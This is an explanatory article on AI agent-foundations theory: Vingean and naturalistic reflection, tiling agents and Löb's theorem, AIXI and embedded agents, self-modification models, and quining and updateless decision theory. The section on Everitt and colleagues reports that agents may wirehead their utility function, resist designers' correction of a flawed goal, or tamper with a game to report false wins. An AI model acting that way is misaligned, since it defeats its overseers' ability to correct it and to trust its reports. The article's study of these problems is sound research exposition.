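# Naturalistic and Vingean Reflection: How an Agent Inside Its Own World Can Approve Changes to Itself

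## Background: agents that build and rewrite agents

Vingean reflection and naturalistic reflection are two topics in the theory of artificial agents that can change their own programs. In this theory, an agent is any system that selects actions based on how they affect a goal. Reflection is an agent's reasoning about reasoning, either its own or that of similar agents. Unlike an ordinary chess program, an agent that can edit its own code can choose to keep its current program or replace it, so it needs a rule for telling a good replacement from a bad one.

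Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed two requirements for that rule in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. Under the Vingean principle, the agent must be able to approve a replacement without first working out everything the replacement will do and think. Under the naturalistic principle, it must judge a change to itself as it would judge a change to anything else in the world. It is difficult to specify an agent that meets both requirements in the same decision and can still approve anything at all, even a copy of itself.

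Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, think people are less likely to specify a superintelligent system directly than to build a generally intelligent system that later creates or becomes one. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasons about what it builds.

### Rewriting oneself as building a successor

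Suppose a program P sets the railway signals at a junction. P writes a new program, Q, over its own file and restarts the computer, and from then on Q sets the signals. P could instead have copied Q onto a second computer, connected that computer to the signals and switched itself off. The effect on the trains is the same in both cases. What happens next depends on Q, and P's last decision that mattered was to let Q run.

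For this reason, the theory treats self-modification as a case of building another agent. A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds, or the later version of an agent that has rewritten itself. The agent that does the building is the *parent*. The size of the edit doesn't matter, because even if P changes one line of its scheduling routine, the result is a complete program, and that whole program moves the signals.

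Demski and Garrabrant (2019) extend the idea in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment. In their view, an agent can improve by making tools, making other agents, or just learning over many years until it is much more capable. They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time.

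The two cases differ in some ways. A parent that stays switched on can watch its successor and perhaps correct it, but a parent loses that chance if it overwrites itself. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent building a separate agent more directly faces the problem of getting the right goal into it, which they call value loading. An edited copy at least starts out with the parent's goal in its code. Treating the copy as a successor is still the cautious choice, because the parent then has to establish that the goal survives the edit rather than assume it.

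### Goals, criteria of action and default outcomes

The simplest models use a *goal* that the world either meets or fails to meet. For the signalling program, the goal might be that no two trains are ever in the same section of track. But the people running a railway also want as many trains as possible to arrive, preferably on time, and "as many as possible" is not a yes-or-no condition. Demski and Garrabrant count this restriction as a real limit on the work, since the results on Vingean reflection up to 2019 covered only narrow kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that aim for an acceptable threshold and stop once they reach it.

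A *criterion of action* is the condition that must hold before an agent takes an action. For example, the signalling program might turn a signal green only when it has a proof that doing so keeps the trains apart. "Approving" an action means only that it meets this criterion. Installing a successor Q is also an action, so the program needs a proof that running Q keeps the trains apart.

If Q never finds a proof for any action, every signal stays red and no train moves. The *default outcome* is the harmless result that follows if a successor never acts, and in this example it meets the goal. The parent then has two cases to consider. Either Q does nothing, which the default outcome covers, or Q acts on the strength of some proof, and the parent has to know that actions Q has proved safe really are safe. Many goals have no such default. A program that keeps an aircraft level cannot fall back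 on doing nothing, so a design that relies on a default outcome would need more work to apply there.

### Formal theories, proof and truth

Here, "proof" means a formal proof, as in logic. A *formal theory* T consists of a precise language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. For example, one rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A *proof* is a finite list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A computer can check the list line by line without understanding the statements. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano Arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. To reason about trains, an agent would need further axioms that describe track, signals and computers.

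A theory is *consistent* if no statement can be both proved and disproved in it. Consistency matters to an agent that acts on proofs because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If T were inconsistent, it would contain a proof for every action that the action keeps the trains apart, even for turning all the signals green, so the criterion of action would not rule out any action.

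A theory is *sound* if every statement it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. A sound theory is always consistent, because a statement and its opposite cannot both be true, but a consistent theory may be unsound. Suppose T has an axiom that section 4 is empty when a goods wagon is standing there. If nothing else in T contradicts the axiom, T may be consistent, and every step from the axiom to "it is safe to send a train into section 4" may be correct, but a train sent there would still hit the wagon. A parent that wants to rely on its successor's proofs therefore needs soundness. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a short wiki entry, describes trust between agents with the same axioms as coming from a formal proof that the conclusions later agents reach will be true.

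So the parent has to reason about what its successor can prove, and it has to do so inside its own theory. At first sight a theory about numbers or trains has no way to mention proofs. Kurt Gödel found one in the 1930s, and it works by turning text into arithmetic:

1. Give every symbol of the language a number.
2. Turn each statement, which is a string of symbols, into a single number. If the symbols have the numbers 3, 7 and 5, one can use them as exponents on the first three primes: 2³ × 3⁷ × 5⁵ = 54,675,000. Since every whole number above 1 has just one factorisation into primes, the original string can always be read back.
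3. Do the same with a proof, which is a list of statements.
4. Checking a proof is now a calculation on numbers, and Peano Arithmetic can express any such calculation. "The number x encodes a proof of the statement with number y" becomes a statement of arithmetic.

"There is a number x that encodes a proof of φ" is then a statement in the language of T, and it amounts to "φ is provable in T". Logicians abbreviate it as □φ. It is easy to confuse □φ with the claim that T contains a proof of φ, which is made about T from outside. If T does contain a proof of φ, then it also contains a proof of □φ, because the proof of φ corresponds to a particular number and T is strong enough to verify that this number encodes a proof of φ.

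The other direction, □φ → φ, is the troublesome one. It reads "if φ is provable in T, then φ", and the set of all such statements, one for each φ, is called the *soundness schema* of T. A set is needed because, as Alfred Tarski showed, T has no formula of its own that means "true", so it cannot express "everything provable is true" in one sentence. By Löb's theorem (1955), no consistent theory of sufficient strength can prove all of these statements about itself, even though each one seems obvious when read as English. Such a theory cannot prove even the single case where φ is a contradiction. That case amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and, as Soares and Fallenstein recall from Gödel, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot rule out its own inconsistency.

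| Notation | Reading |
|---|---|
| T | a formal theory; T₁, T₂, … where several agents use different ones |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, … | a parent, its successor, that agent's successor, and so on |
| φ → ψ | if φ, then ψ |
| ¬φ | not φ |
| ⊥ | a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1 |
| T ⊢ φ | T contains a proof of φ (a remark about T from outside) |
| □φ, or □_T φ | "φ is provable in T" (a statement in the language of T) |
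| □φ → φ | one member of the soundness schema |
| ¬□⊥ | "T is consistent" |
| G | the goal |
| Do(b) | the agent takes action b |
| T ⊢ Do(b) → G | the proof-based criterion of action: T contains a proof that if the agent takes b, the goal holds |

### The three principles

According to the *Vingean principle*, an agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do and think, since a parent that could foresee all of this would already be as capable as the successor. The parent may still know general facts, such as the successor's goal and its criterion for choosing actions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city but not each step on foot, trusting their later self to manage the rest.

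Under the *naturalistic principle*, an agent must judge changes to itself by the same criterion as changes to anything else in the world, and form beliefs about itself in the same way as beliefs about anything else, because it is itself part of the world. For example, a carpenter who can no longer see her pencil marks might fit a brighter lamp or have a cataract operation. She compares the two by how well each would let her see the marks, and she takes the optician's measurement of her eye as seriously as a light meter's reading of the room.

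The *tiling principle* is the requirement that an agent be able to approve successors built like itself, for any number of generations. The name comes from floor tiles, which can repeat one pattern indefinitely. For example, if each committee of a club had to relax the club's rules slightly to appoint the next committee, the fiftieth might operate under very different rules from the first.

Of the first two principles, the Vingean one concerns how much a parent may need to know about a successor, and the naturalistic one concerns whether the agent may treat itself as a special kind of object. A design can satisfy either principle and violate the other, so a designer has to check for both. For example, a signalling program might treat its own code like any other file but install a new version only after simulating every signal that version would ever set. This program violates only the Vingean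 principle. Another program might approve successors from general facts about their design but have a special clause that counts any edit to its own code as safe. It violates only the naturalistic principle.

### How the principles got their names

The idea that machines might design better machines is much older than the 2013 paper. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at all such activities could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote about how this would limit prediction. In a recollection quoted on the Arbital wiki page *Vinge's Law*, he describes trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter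 that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology seriously had come up against "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge was describing a limit on authors and forecasters. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned it into a condition on agents. Soares and Fallenstein credit them with the name "Vingean principle" but use it slightly differently, for the observation that a parent cannot check what a smarter successor would do in every situation. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, uses it the same way. The condition on agents follows from this observation, because a criterion that required complete foresight would reject every successor worth building.

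The naturalistic principle's name did not last as well. MIRI's 2014 agenda put "realistic world-models" and "Vingean reflection" under separate headings, with decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty between them. Under the first heading, MIRI asked how an agent should learn about an environment that contains and computes the agent, a problem it called naturalized induction. This covers the half of the naturalistic principle that concerns beliefs. The other half, that changes inside and outside the agent should be judged by one criterion, had no heading of its own. Demski and Garrabrant kept a similar division in 2019, with self-reference under "embedded world-models" and Vingean reflection under "robust delegation". But they begin their discussion of delegation by remarking that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, which is essentially the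 naturalistic principle without the name. They also warn that their headings divide up a single problem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer their formalism as a design for a real AI, or argue that the logical difficulty would prevent anyone from building one. In 2015, MIRI likewise called it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but held that proof was the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Soares and Fallenstein gave two reasons for studying the proof-based model anyway. First, an agent about to make a dangerous change to itself might require something close to formal verification, as engineers do for autopilot software. Second, many of the obstacles that Gödel's work creates for proof-based agents had already reappeared in early systems that combine logic with probability. The second reason is stronger because it is a mathematical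 finding, while the first is a guess about how future agents will work.

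## How self-modification differs for an agent outside and inside its world

The signalling program from the railway example can overwrite its own file because the file sits on a disk at the junction, where a power surge or a technician could also alter it. The program is an *embedded agent*, meaning that it is part of its environment, which runs its program and can change it. Most formal models of general intelligence instead describe a *Cartesian agent*, which is separate from its environment and linked to it only by observations and actions. The name recalls Descartes's view that the mind is not part of the physical world.

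### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The standard Cartesian agent is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His review of the theory, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), presents AIXI as the agent with the highest possible score on a measure of performance across a large range of environments. Researchers still use the theory as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats it as the well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence.

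At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the environment as a Turing machine, an idealised computer. One of its tapes carries the agent's actions in, another carries observations and rewards out, and none leads to the agent's own program.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its percepts. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which favours simple explanations: a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its history and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. With two steps to go, it picks the first action a₁ that maximises

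Σ_{e₁} max_{a₂} Σ_{e₂} (r₁ + r₂) · w(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the percepts, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards they contain, and w is the total weight of the programs that output e₁e₂ in response to a₁a₂. Demski and Garrabrant give the general formula, which alternates max and Σ in the same way for any number of steps.

The term that matters for self-modification is max_{a₂}. The value of the first action depends on what the agent does next, and the formula assumes this will be the best available action. For example, if a door leads to a room with two levers, one worth 9 and the other worth 0, AIXI values opening the door at 9. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that AIXI assumes its future versions will maximise expected utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. AIXI therefore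 never has to consider whether its later self will reason well, and none of its hypotheses describes a later self that pulls the wrong lever.

This assumption is sensible for someone playing a video game, because nothing in the game can rewire the player's brain. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes this as the usual comparison. For a robot, the assumption can be a serious mistake. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where the radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them. Wyeth's patch, "hardened AIXI", recalculates at every step which actions the agent really took, so that it can treat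 the corruption as a feature of the environment.

### A Cartesian agent that can change its policy or its goal

A Cartesian model can still include self-modification if some actions change the agent's own decision rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives such a model. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. Each action consists of a move in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its current policy stays as it is. In a variant, the agent chooses its next *utility function*, which scores each history between 0 and 1, and its later self tries to maximise it. Learning from experience doesn't count as self-modification here, because a policy can already specify different actions for different histories.

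The agent can make any change to itself at any time, so whether it stays the same depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the new policy will choose its actions after a modification.

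Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. Suppose, for illustration, that good play earns 0.6 per step on average, aimless play earns 0.1, and each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. A constant 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and good play forever is worth 6. If the agent makes one more good move and its later self plays aimlessly, the original utility function gives a total of 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5.

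| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Value of leaving it alone | Value of setting it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues proved the general version of each row. Setting the utility function to 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it might ruin itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it actually switches to performs equally well by the original utility function. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had shown that an agent that requires a strict gain in value before any change would not modify itself. The newer theorem also covers ties, showing that the agent's changes are harmless even when it chooses freely among equally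 good options.

Designers therefore don't need to add an explicit penalty for self-modification, and the agent can remain free to make useful changes, such as rewriting itself to run faster. But Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since the realistic value is just the expected score by the original utility function. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

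The guarantee also depends on perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. Because such an agent discounts the future, a large loss far ahead can look smaller than ε today. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the worst-case loss from step t onwards is, up to a constant factor,

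min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this reaches 10, the most that any agent can earn, at step 67. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does much better. Its worst-case loss is about 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 here, and doesn't grow with time. These worst cases don't show that a typical imperfect agent would decline this way, but they do mean we can't assume that a proof about ideal agents holds for nearly ideal ones.

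In all these models, the agent changes only when it chooses to. A realistic agent also doesn't need to wonder whether its successor will reason well, because it calculates the successor's value from the successor's complete policy, meaning what the successor would do in every possible history. A parent that follows the Vingean principle doesn't have that complete policy. Tětek and colleagues note a more basic problem for an agent inside its world. Without a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, it may be impossible to define which changes count as self-modification.

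### Orseau and Ring's embedded agent

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), move the agent into its environment in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's code and memory. The current policy proposes the next one, but the environment delivers the policy that will run, which may be different. The model no longer needs a separate channel for observations, because the environment can write them into the agent's memory. But a device outside the world, with unlimited computing power, still runs the code.

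In the second stage, the environment runs the code as well, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides. This rules out AIXI, which would compute forever without taking a single action if someone tried to build it exactly as defined. Fallenstein and Soares summarise the finished model in five parts:

- Π is the set of policies, and π_t is the state of the agent at time t, including its code and memory.
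- ρ(π_{t+1} | π₁, …, π_t) is the probability that the environment produces π_{t+1} next, given all the earlier policies.
- u(π₁, …, π_t) is the utility at time t, between 0 and 1.
- γ_t is the weight of time t, and the weights have a finite sum.
- l is the maximum length of the first policy in bits, and Π_l is the set of policies within that limit.

The optimal first policy π* is then the π₁ in Π_l that maximises the expected value of

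γ₁u(π₁) + γ₂u(π₁, π₂) + γ₃u(π₁, π₂, π₃) + …

where the probabilities come from ρ. Without the limit l, the best first policy might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to use for the first version. It applies only to π₁, since the environment determines how long the later policies are.

For example, suppose heat in a signal cabin can corrupt the computer's memory. A fast program earns 1 per step, but at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of turning into a broken program that earns 0 forever. A shielded program, which keeps spare copies of its own code, earns only 0.8 per step but has a 1 per cent chance of breaking. If each step again counts for 90 per cent of the previous one, the fast program is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, and the shielded one is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 7.3. A Cartesian calculation,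 in which the program never changes, gives 10 for the fast program and 8 for the shielded one, so an agent using it would choose the wrong program.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a block of cells, and the utility is 1 for as long as a particular pattern in the block, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The optimal first policy is the starting block whose heart survives longest on average. Such a block may have to detect and avoid gliders, but it doesn't need to represent the goal anywhere in its cells. The heart may also drift from its starting position, in which case π_t is just the region of the grid that the utility function evaluates.

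Once the world is running, everything the agent does is part of the environment's computation, so the only real choice in this model is the programmers' choice of π₁. Demski and Garrabrant see this as a weakness because the definition takes the viewpoint of a super-intelligent designer looking at the world from outside, which an embedded agent can't do. Wyeth and Hutter think the model may capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

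Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent choosing its next version faces the same problem as the programmers who chose its first one. The agent would treat later versions of itself as ordinary parts of the environment and would have to convince itself that they behave well. This is difficult because it has to reason about a system at least as powerful as itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this difficulty by ranking all possible agents from outside and picking the best one, whether or not it can reason about itself. They therefore define a good first policy but don't explain how an agent inside the world could find one.

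### A one-step model with a boundary that can break

To make the problem easier to study, Fallenstein and Soares reduce it to one decision at a time. The agent makes an observation and takes an action, and the action covers both its outward behaviour and the internal state it leaves itself in. Moving a robot arm, rewriting the code and leaving the code alone are therefore all the same kind of choice. If an action a leaves behind a successor with policy π′, its expected utility is

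U(a) = P(\*) · U(\*) + Σ_o P(o) · U(o, π′(o))

P(o) is the probability that the successor makes observation o, and π′(o) is the action it then takes. The symbol \* stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which the agent can no longer be described as observing and then acting. For the signalling program, this could happen if water got into the computer.

Suppose the program is considering an upgrade. There is a 0.1 chance that water gets in, with utility 0.2. Otherwise the new version sees light traffic or heavy traffic, each with probability 0.45, and its responses are worth 0.9 and 0.5. The upgrade is then worth

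0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.225 = 0.65

A model without \* must divide all the probability between the two kinds of traffic, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Suppose the program could instead have the cabinet sealed, which is worth 0.68 and carries no risk of breakdown. Sealing is worse than the 0.70 option in this model, but adding \* makes it the better choice. The two options are equally good when the chance of a breakdown is 4 per cent, so even a fairly small risk can change the decision.

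The other difference from AIXI is that π′(o) replaces the max in AIXI's formula. If one response to heavy traffic were worth 0.8 but the new version would still choose the one worth 0.5, the parent should use 0.5. If it assumed the best response instead, it would value the upgrade at 0.785 and choose it over sealing the cabinet. So the parent has to know something about how its successor makes decisions. Fallenstein and Soares don't require it to calculate the utility of every response. It has only a definition of the utility function, which it can reason about in general terms.

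The treatment of \* is crude because one number has to cover every kind of breakdown, from a wet circuit board to a thief who reprograms the computer, and the model doesn't describe what happens afterwards. In Orseau and Ring's model, ρ would cover each of these cases separately, but someone would have to know ρ in much more detail. The one-step model is easier to use because it keeps the Cartesian picture where it works.

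Predicting one's later actions also has a drawback. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that wants to get to another island and is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, it could choose to swim or to sink and drown. AIXI would jump in because it assumes it will make the best choice later. An agent that only predicts its later choices may consider sinking too likely, so it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally in a deterministic environment, but he has since marked the theorem as broken.

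An agent also needs a way to learn what it will do. The most direct approach is to treat actions and percepts as one long sequence and look for programs that explain all of it. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this design, which they call joint AIXI. Its own choices are harder to compute than any process among its hypotheses, so it may never learn to predict them. They proved that joint AIXI fails, for some sequences of actions, to learn even an environment that just copies its last action back to it. But an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. After a standard correction to its probabilities, it does learn deterministic environments. AIXI variants with reflective oracles, idealised devices for reasoning about equally powerful machines, avoid the mismatch between choices and hypotheses but still need unlimited computation.

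### Environments that respond to what the agent would do

If an agent's program is part of the world, other things in the world can read it or run a copy. The agent's rewards may then depend on what it would do in situations that never come up. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) calls such settings *extended environments*. The next percept in an ordinary environment depends on the history of actions and percepts, but in an extended environment it can also depend on the agent's policy π, which the environment can simulate on any history.

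In an example called Tempting Button, an agent goes from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms have a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In a room without one, the environment simulates the agent in the same room with a button added, and the real agent gets −1 if the simulated one pushes it and +1 if it doesn't. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages −0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5.

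In one environment, the best policy is never to push a button, even though pushing it gives an immediate reward and has no bad consequences later. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps. Three averaged between −0.45 and −0.50 per turn, close to the score for always pushing, and the best, PPO, averaged −0.24. These algorithms learn from what follows their actions, but in a room without a button, nothing they do affects the reward. To do well, an agent would have to consider what it would do if there were a button.

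Tempting Button also shows a limit of the theorem about realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts depend only on the agent's moves in the world, not on its modifications. In Tempting Button, an agent that switched from always pushing to never pushing would get different rewards in the rooms without buttons, even if it behaved the same way there. The switch is worth 1 per turn on average, but a model that evaluates only the agent's actual moves would miss the gain in those rooms. Still, no design can do well in every extended environment because, as Orseau and Ring point out, for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent 0 and every other agent 1.

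An environment doesn't need a copy of the agent's program to respond in this way. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who has a good understanding of how she thinks. Bob then states the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she has one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. So before she draws, Alice should want to be someone who hides even a low card.

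Copies of an agent raise the same problem. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other, and they always make the same choice. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI's separation of agent and environment fails to capture such cases.

The table sets out what each kind of agent has to work out before it changes itself.

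| Kind of agent | Questions before a change |
|---|---|
| Cartesian agent with a fixed program, such as AIXI | None, because no action can change the program |
| Cartesian agent that can choose its next policy or utility function | Which utility function should score the future? What will the new policy do? |
| Embedded agent | How will the successor choose its actions, and will the environment let it run properly? What else could change its program? What happens if the boundary breaks down? |
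| Embedded agent that others can simulate or predict | All the questions for an embedded agent, and how will others respond to what the successor would do in situations that may never arise? |

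## Giving an agent a description of itself by quining

An embedded agent's model of the world has to include the computer that runs the agent. That computer stores the agent's program and its model, so the model seems to have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a problem of size. To model its environment in every detail, an agent would have to contain a self-model as big as the whole agent, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

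An agent can avoid the regress for one important part of itself, its program. It can store a shorter text and build its complete source code from that, so it doesn't have to store a complete copy. *Quining* means writing a program so that it can construct and use its own complete source code. The word comes from *quine*, a program that prints itself, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

### A template and its quoted copy

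The trick also works in English. Anyone who obeys the following instruction ends up writing out the whole instruction:

> Write this phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write this phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

The same words appear twice, once as a command and once in quotation marks as the text to copy. The quoted text is only half of the instruction, so it doesn't have to contain itself.

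Here is a program in the Python language that builds its own source code and then counts the characters in it:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

The text in quotation marks is the template. In it, `\n` stands for a line break, `%%` for a single percent sign and `%r` for a gap. The operation `t % t` fills the gap in `t` with a quoted copy of `t`.

| Line | What the computer does | Result |
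|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores the template under the name t | t has three lines, and the first, `t = %r`, has a gap in it |
| 2 | Fills the gap with a quoted copy of t and turns `%%` into `%` | me is the complete program, character for character |
| 3 | Counts the characters in me and prints the number | 67 |

Line 2 turns the template's first line into `t = ` followed by the whole template in quotation marks, which is line 1 of the program. The template's other two lines become lines 2 and 3. The regress stops because the template has a gap where a copy of the template would otherwise have to go.

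A designer can replace the counting in line 3 with any other code, as long as the same code also goes into the template. The file is then a little more than twice as long as the new code. The signalling program at the railway junction, for example, could build its own source and compare it with the file on its disk.

### The recursion theorem and the diagonal lemma

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that this is possible for every program. Suppose Q is a program with two inputs, a program text x and some other input y. Kleene's *recursion theorem* guarantees a program e that does on any y what Q does on e and y:

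e(y) = Q(e, y)

A designer can therefore write Q as if someone were going to hand the agent its own source code, and the theorem turns Q into a program that needs no such help. The proof has the same structure as the Python example:

1. Let S(x, z) be the text of the program that results from fixing x's first input as z. Producing this text is a routine edit, so a program can do it.
2. Let d be the program that, on inputs x and y, runs Q on S(x, x) and y.
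3. Let e be S(d, d).
4. Then e(y) = d(d, y) = Q(S(d, d), y) = Q(e, y).

Here d is the template, and S(d, d) fills its gap with a copy of d. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that the same technique can give two programs access to each other's source code.

The *diagonal lemma* does for statements what the recursion theorem does for programs. Write ⌜φ⌝ for the number that encodes the statement φ in Gödel's scheme, and ↔ for "if and only if". For every property F that a sufficiently strong theory T can express, there is a statement φ such that

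T ⊢ φ ↔ F(⌜φ⌝)

To construct φ, let sub(n) be the number of the statement obtained by putting n into the gap of formula number n. Let b be the number of the formula F(sub(x)), where x marks the gap, and let φ be F(sub(b)). Since sub(b) is the number of φ, φ is true exactly when its own number has the property F. If F means "encodes a statement that T cannot prove", then φ is equivalent to the statement that T cannot prove φ, which Gödel used to prove his incompleteness theorem.

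### An agent that finds its own program in the world

Once an agent has its own source code, it can treat its decision as a fact about the world:

1. It constructs its source code by quining.
2. It searches its model of the world for the places where that program runs.
3. For each available action a, it works out how good the world would be if the program gave the answer a.
4. It takes the action with the best result.

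*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, follows this pattern. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write Dai's first version of the rule as

π\*(o) = argmax_a E(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here o is an observation, π\* is the agent's policy and u is utility. The rule picks the action a with the highest expected utility conditional on π\* mapping o to a. It is called "updateless" because the expectation uses the agent's prior, its probabilities before any observations.

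The definition looks circular because π\* is on both sides. Demski and colleagues remark that quines resolve this. On the left, π\*(o) is the action the program will eventually output. On the right, it is part of a sentence in the agent's own language, roughly "the program with this source code answers o with a". The agent needs its source code to write that sentence, but it doesn't need to know its answer. The calculation works because the agent doesn't yet know what it will do. If it did, the sentence would be a tautology for one action and a contradiction for all the others.

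The counterfactual mugging puzzle shows why it matters where the agent finds its program. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads and, if so, gives it $100. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories of rational choice, refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads, because the $10 is then a pure loss. A UDT agent finds its program in two places, in itself after heads and in Omega's prediction after tails. It therefore values a policy of paying when asked at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 and a policy of refusing at $0, so it pays.

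The rule can still fail to coordinate an agent with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, says that this is now the second time and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5 and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability q, green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q, so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds. Dai's revised rule avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once:

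π\* = argmax_π E(u | π\* = π)

The revised agent presses green both times. But it has to settle its response to every possible observation in one huge calculation, which Demski and colleagues consider infeasible for a powerful agent. They prove tiling theorems for both rules, but the theorem for the revised rule involves no real trust between an earlier and a later self, because the agent makes all its choices in that one calculation.

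### What the source code doesn't tell the agent

An agent can have its own source code without knowing what that code will output. If it tried to find out by running a copy of itself and waiting for the answer, the copy would start by running another copy, and none of them would ever finish. No other method works for every program either. If a program could correctly predict the output of all programs, anyone could write a program that builds its own source code, gives it to the predictor and does the opposite of what is predicted. An agent can still know general facts about its decisions. For example, one theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes only that the agent knows its action will be whatever the UDT rule selects, without knowing which action that is.

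The agent also can't learn from its source code which physical object it is. The signalling program might find its own text on the computer at the junction, on a backup disk and in a simulator at a training school, but only the junction computer moves real signals. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal in which the agent keeps its introspective self-knowledge separate from its hypotheses about the universe and connects the two with a "bridging hypothesis". They doubt this is the right structure, and say it is certainly not how we imagine babies learning.

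Even finding every copy is hard. The signalling program rewritten in another programming language would give the same answers, but a search for matching text would miss it. For programs that are merely similar, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent's control over them should drop sharply as their correlation with its own choices weakens, but they don't know how this would work.

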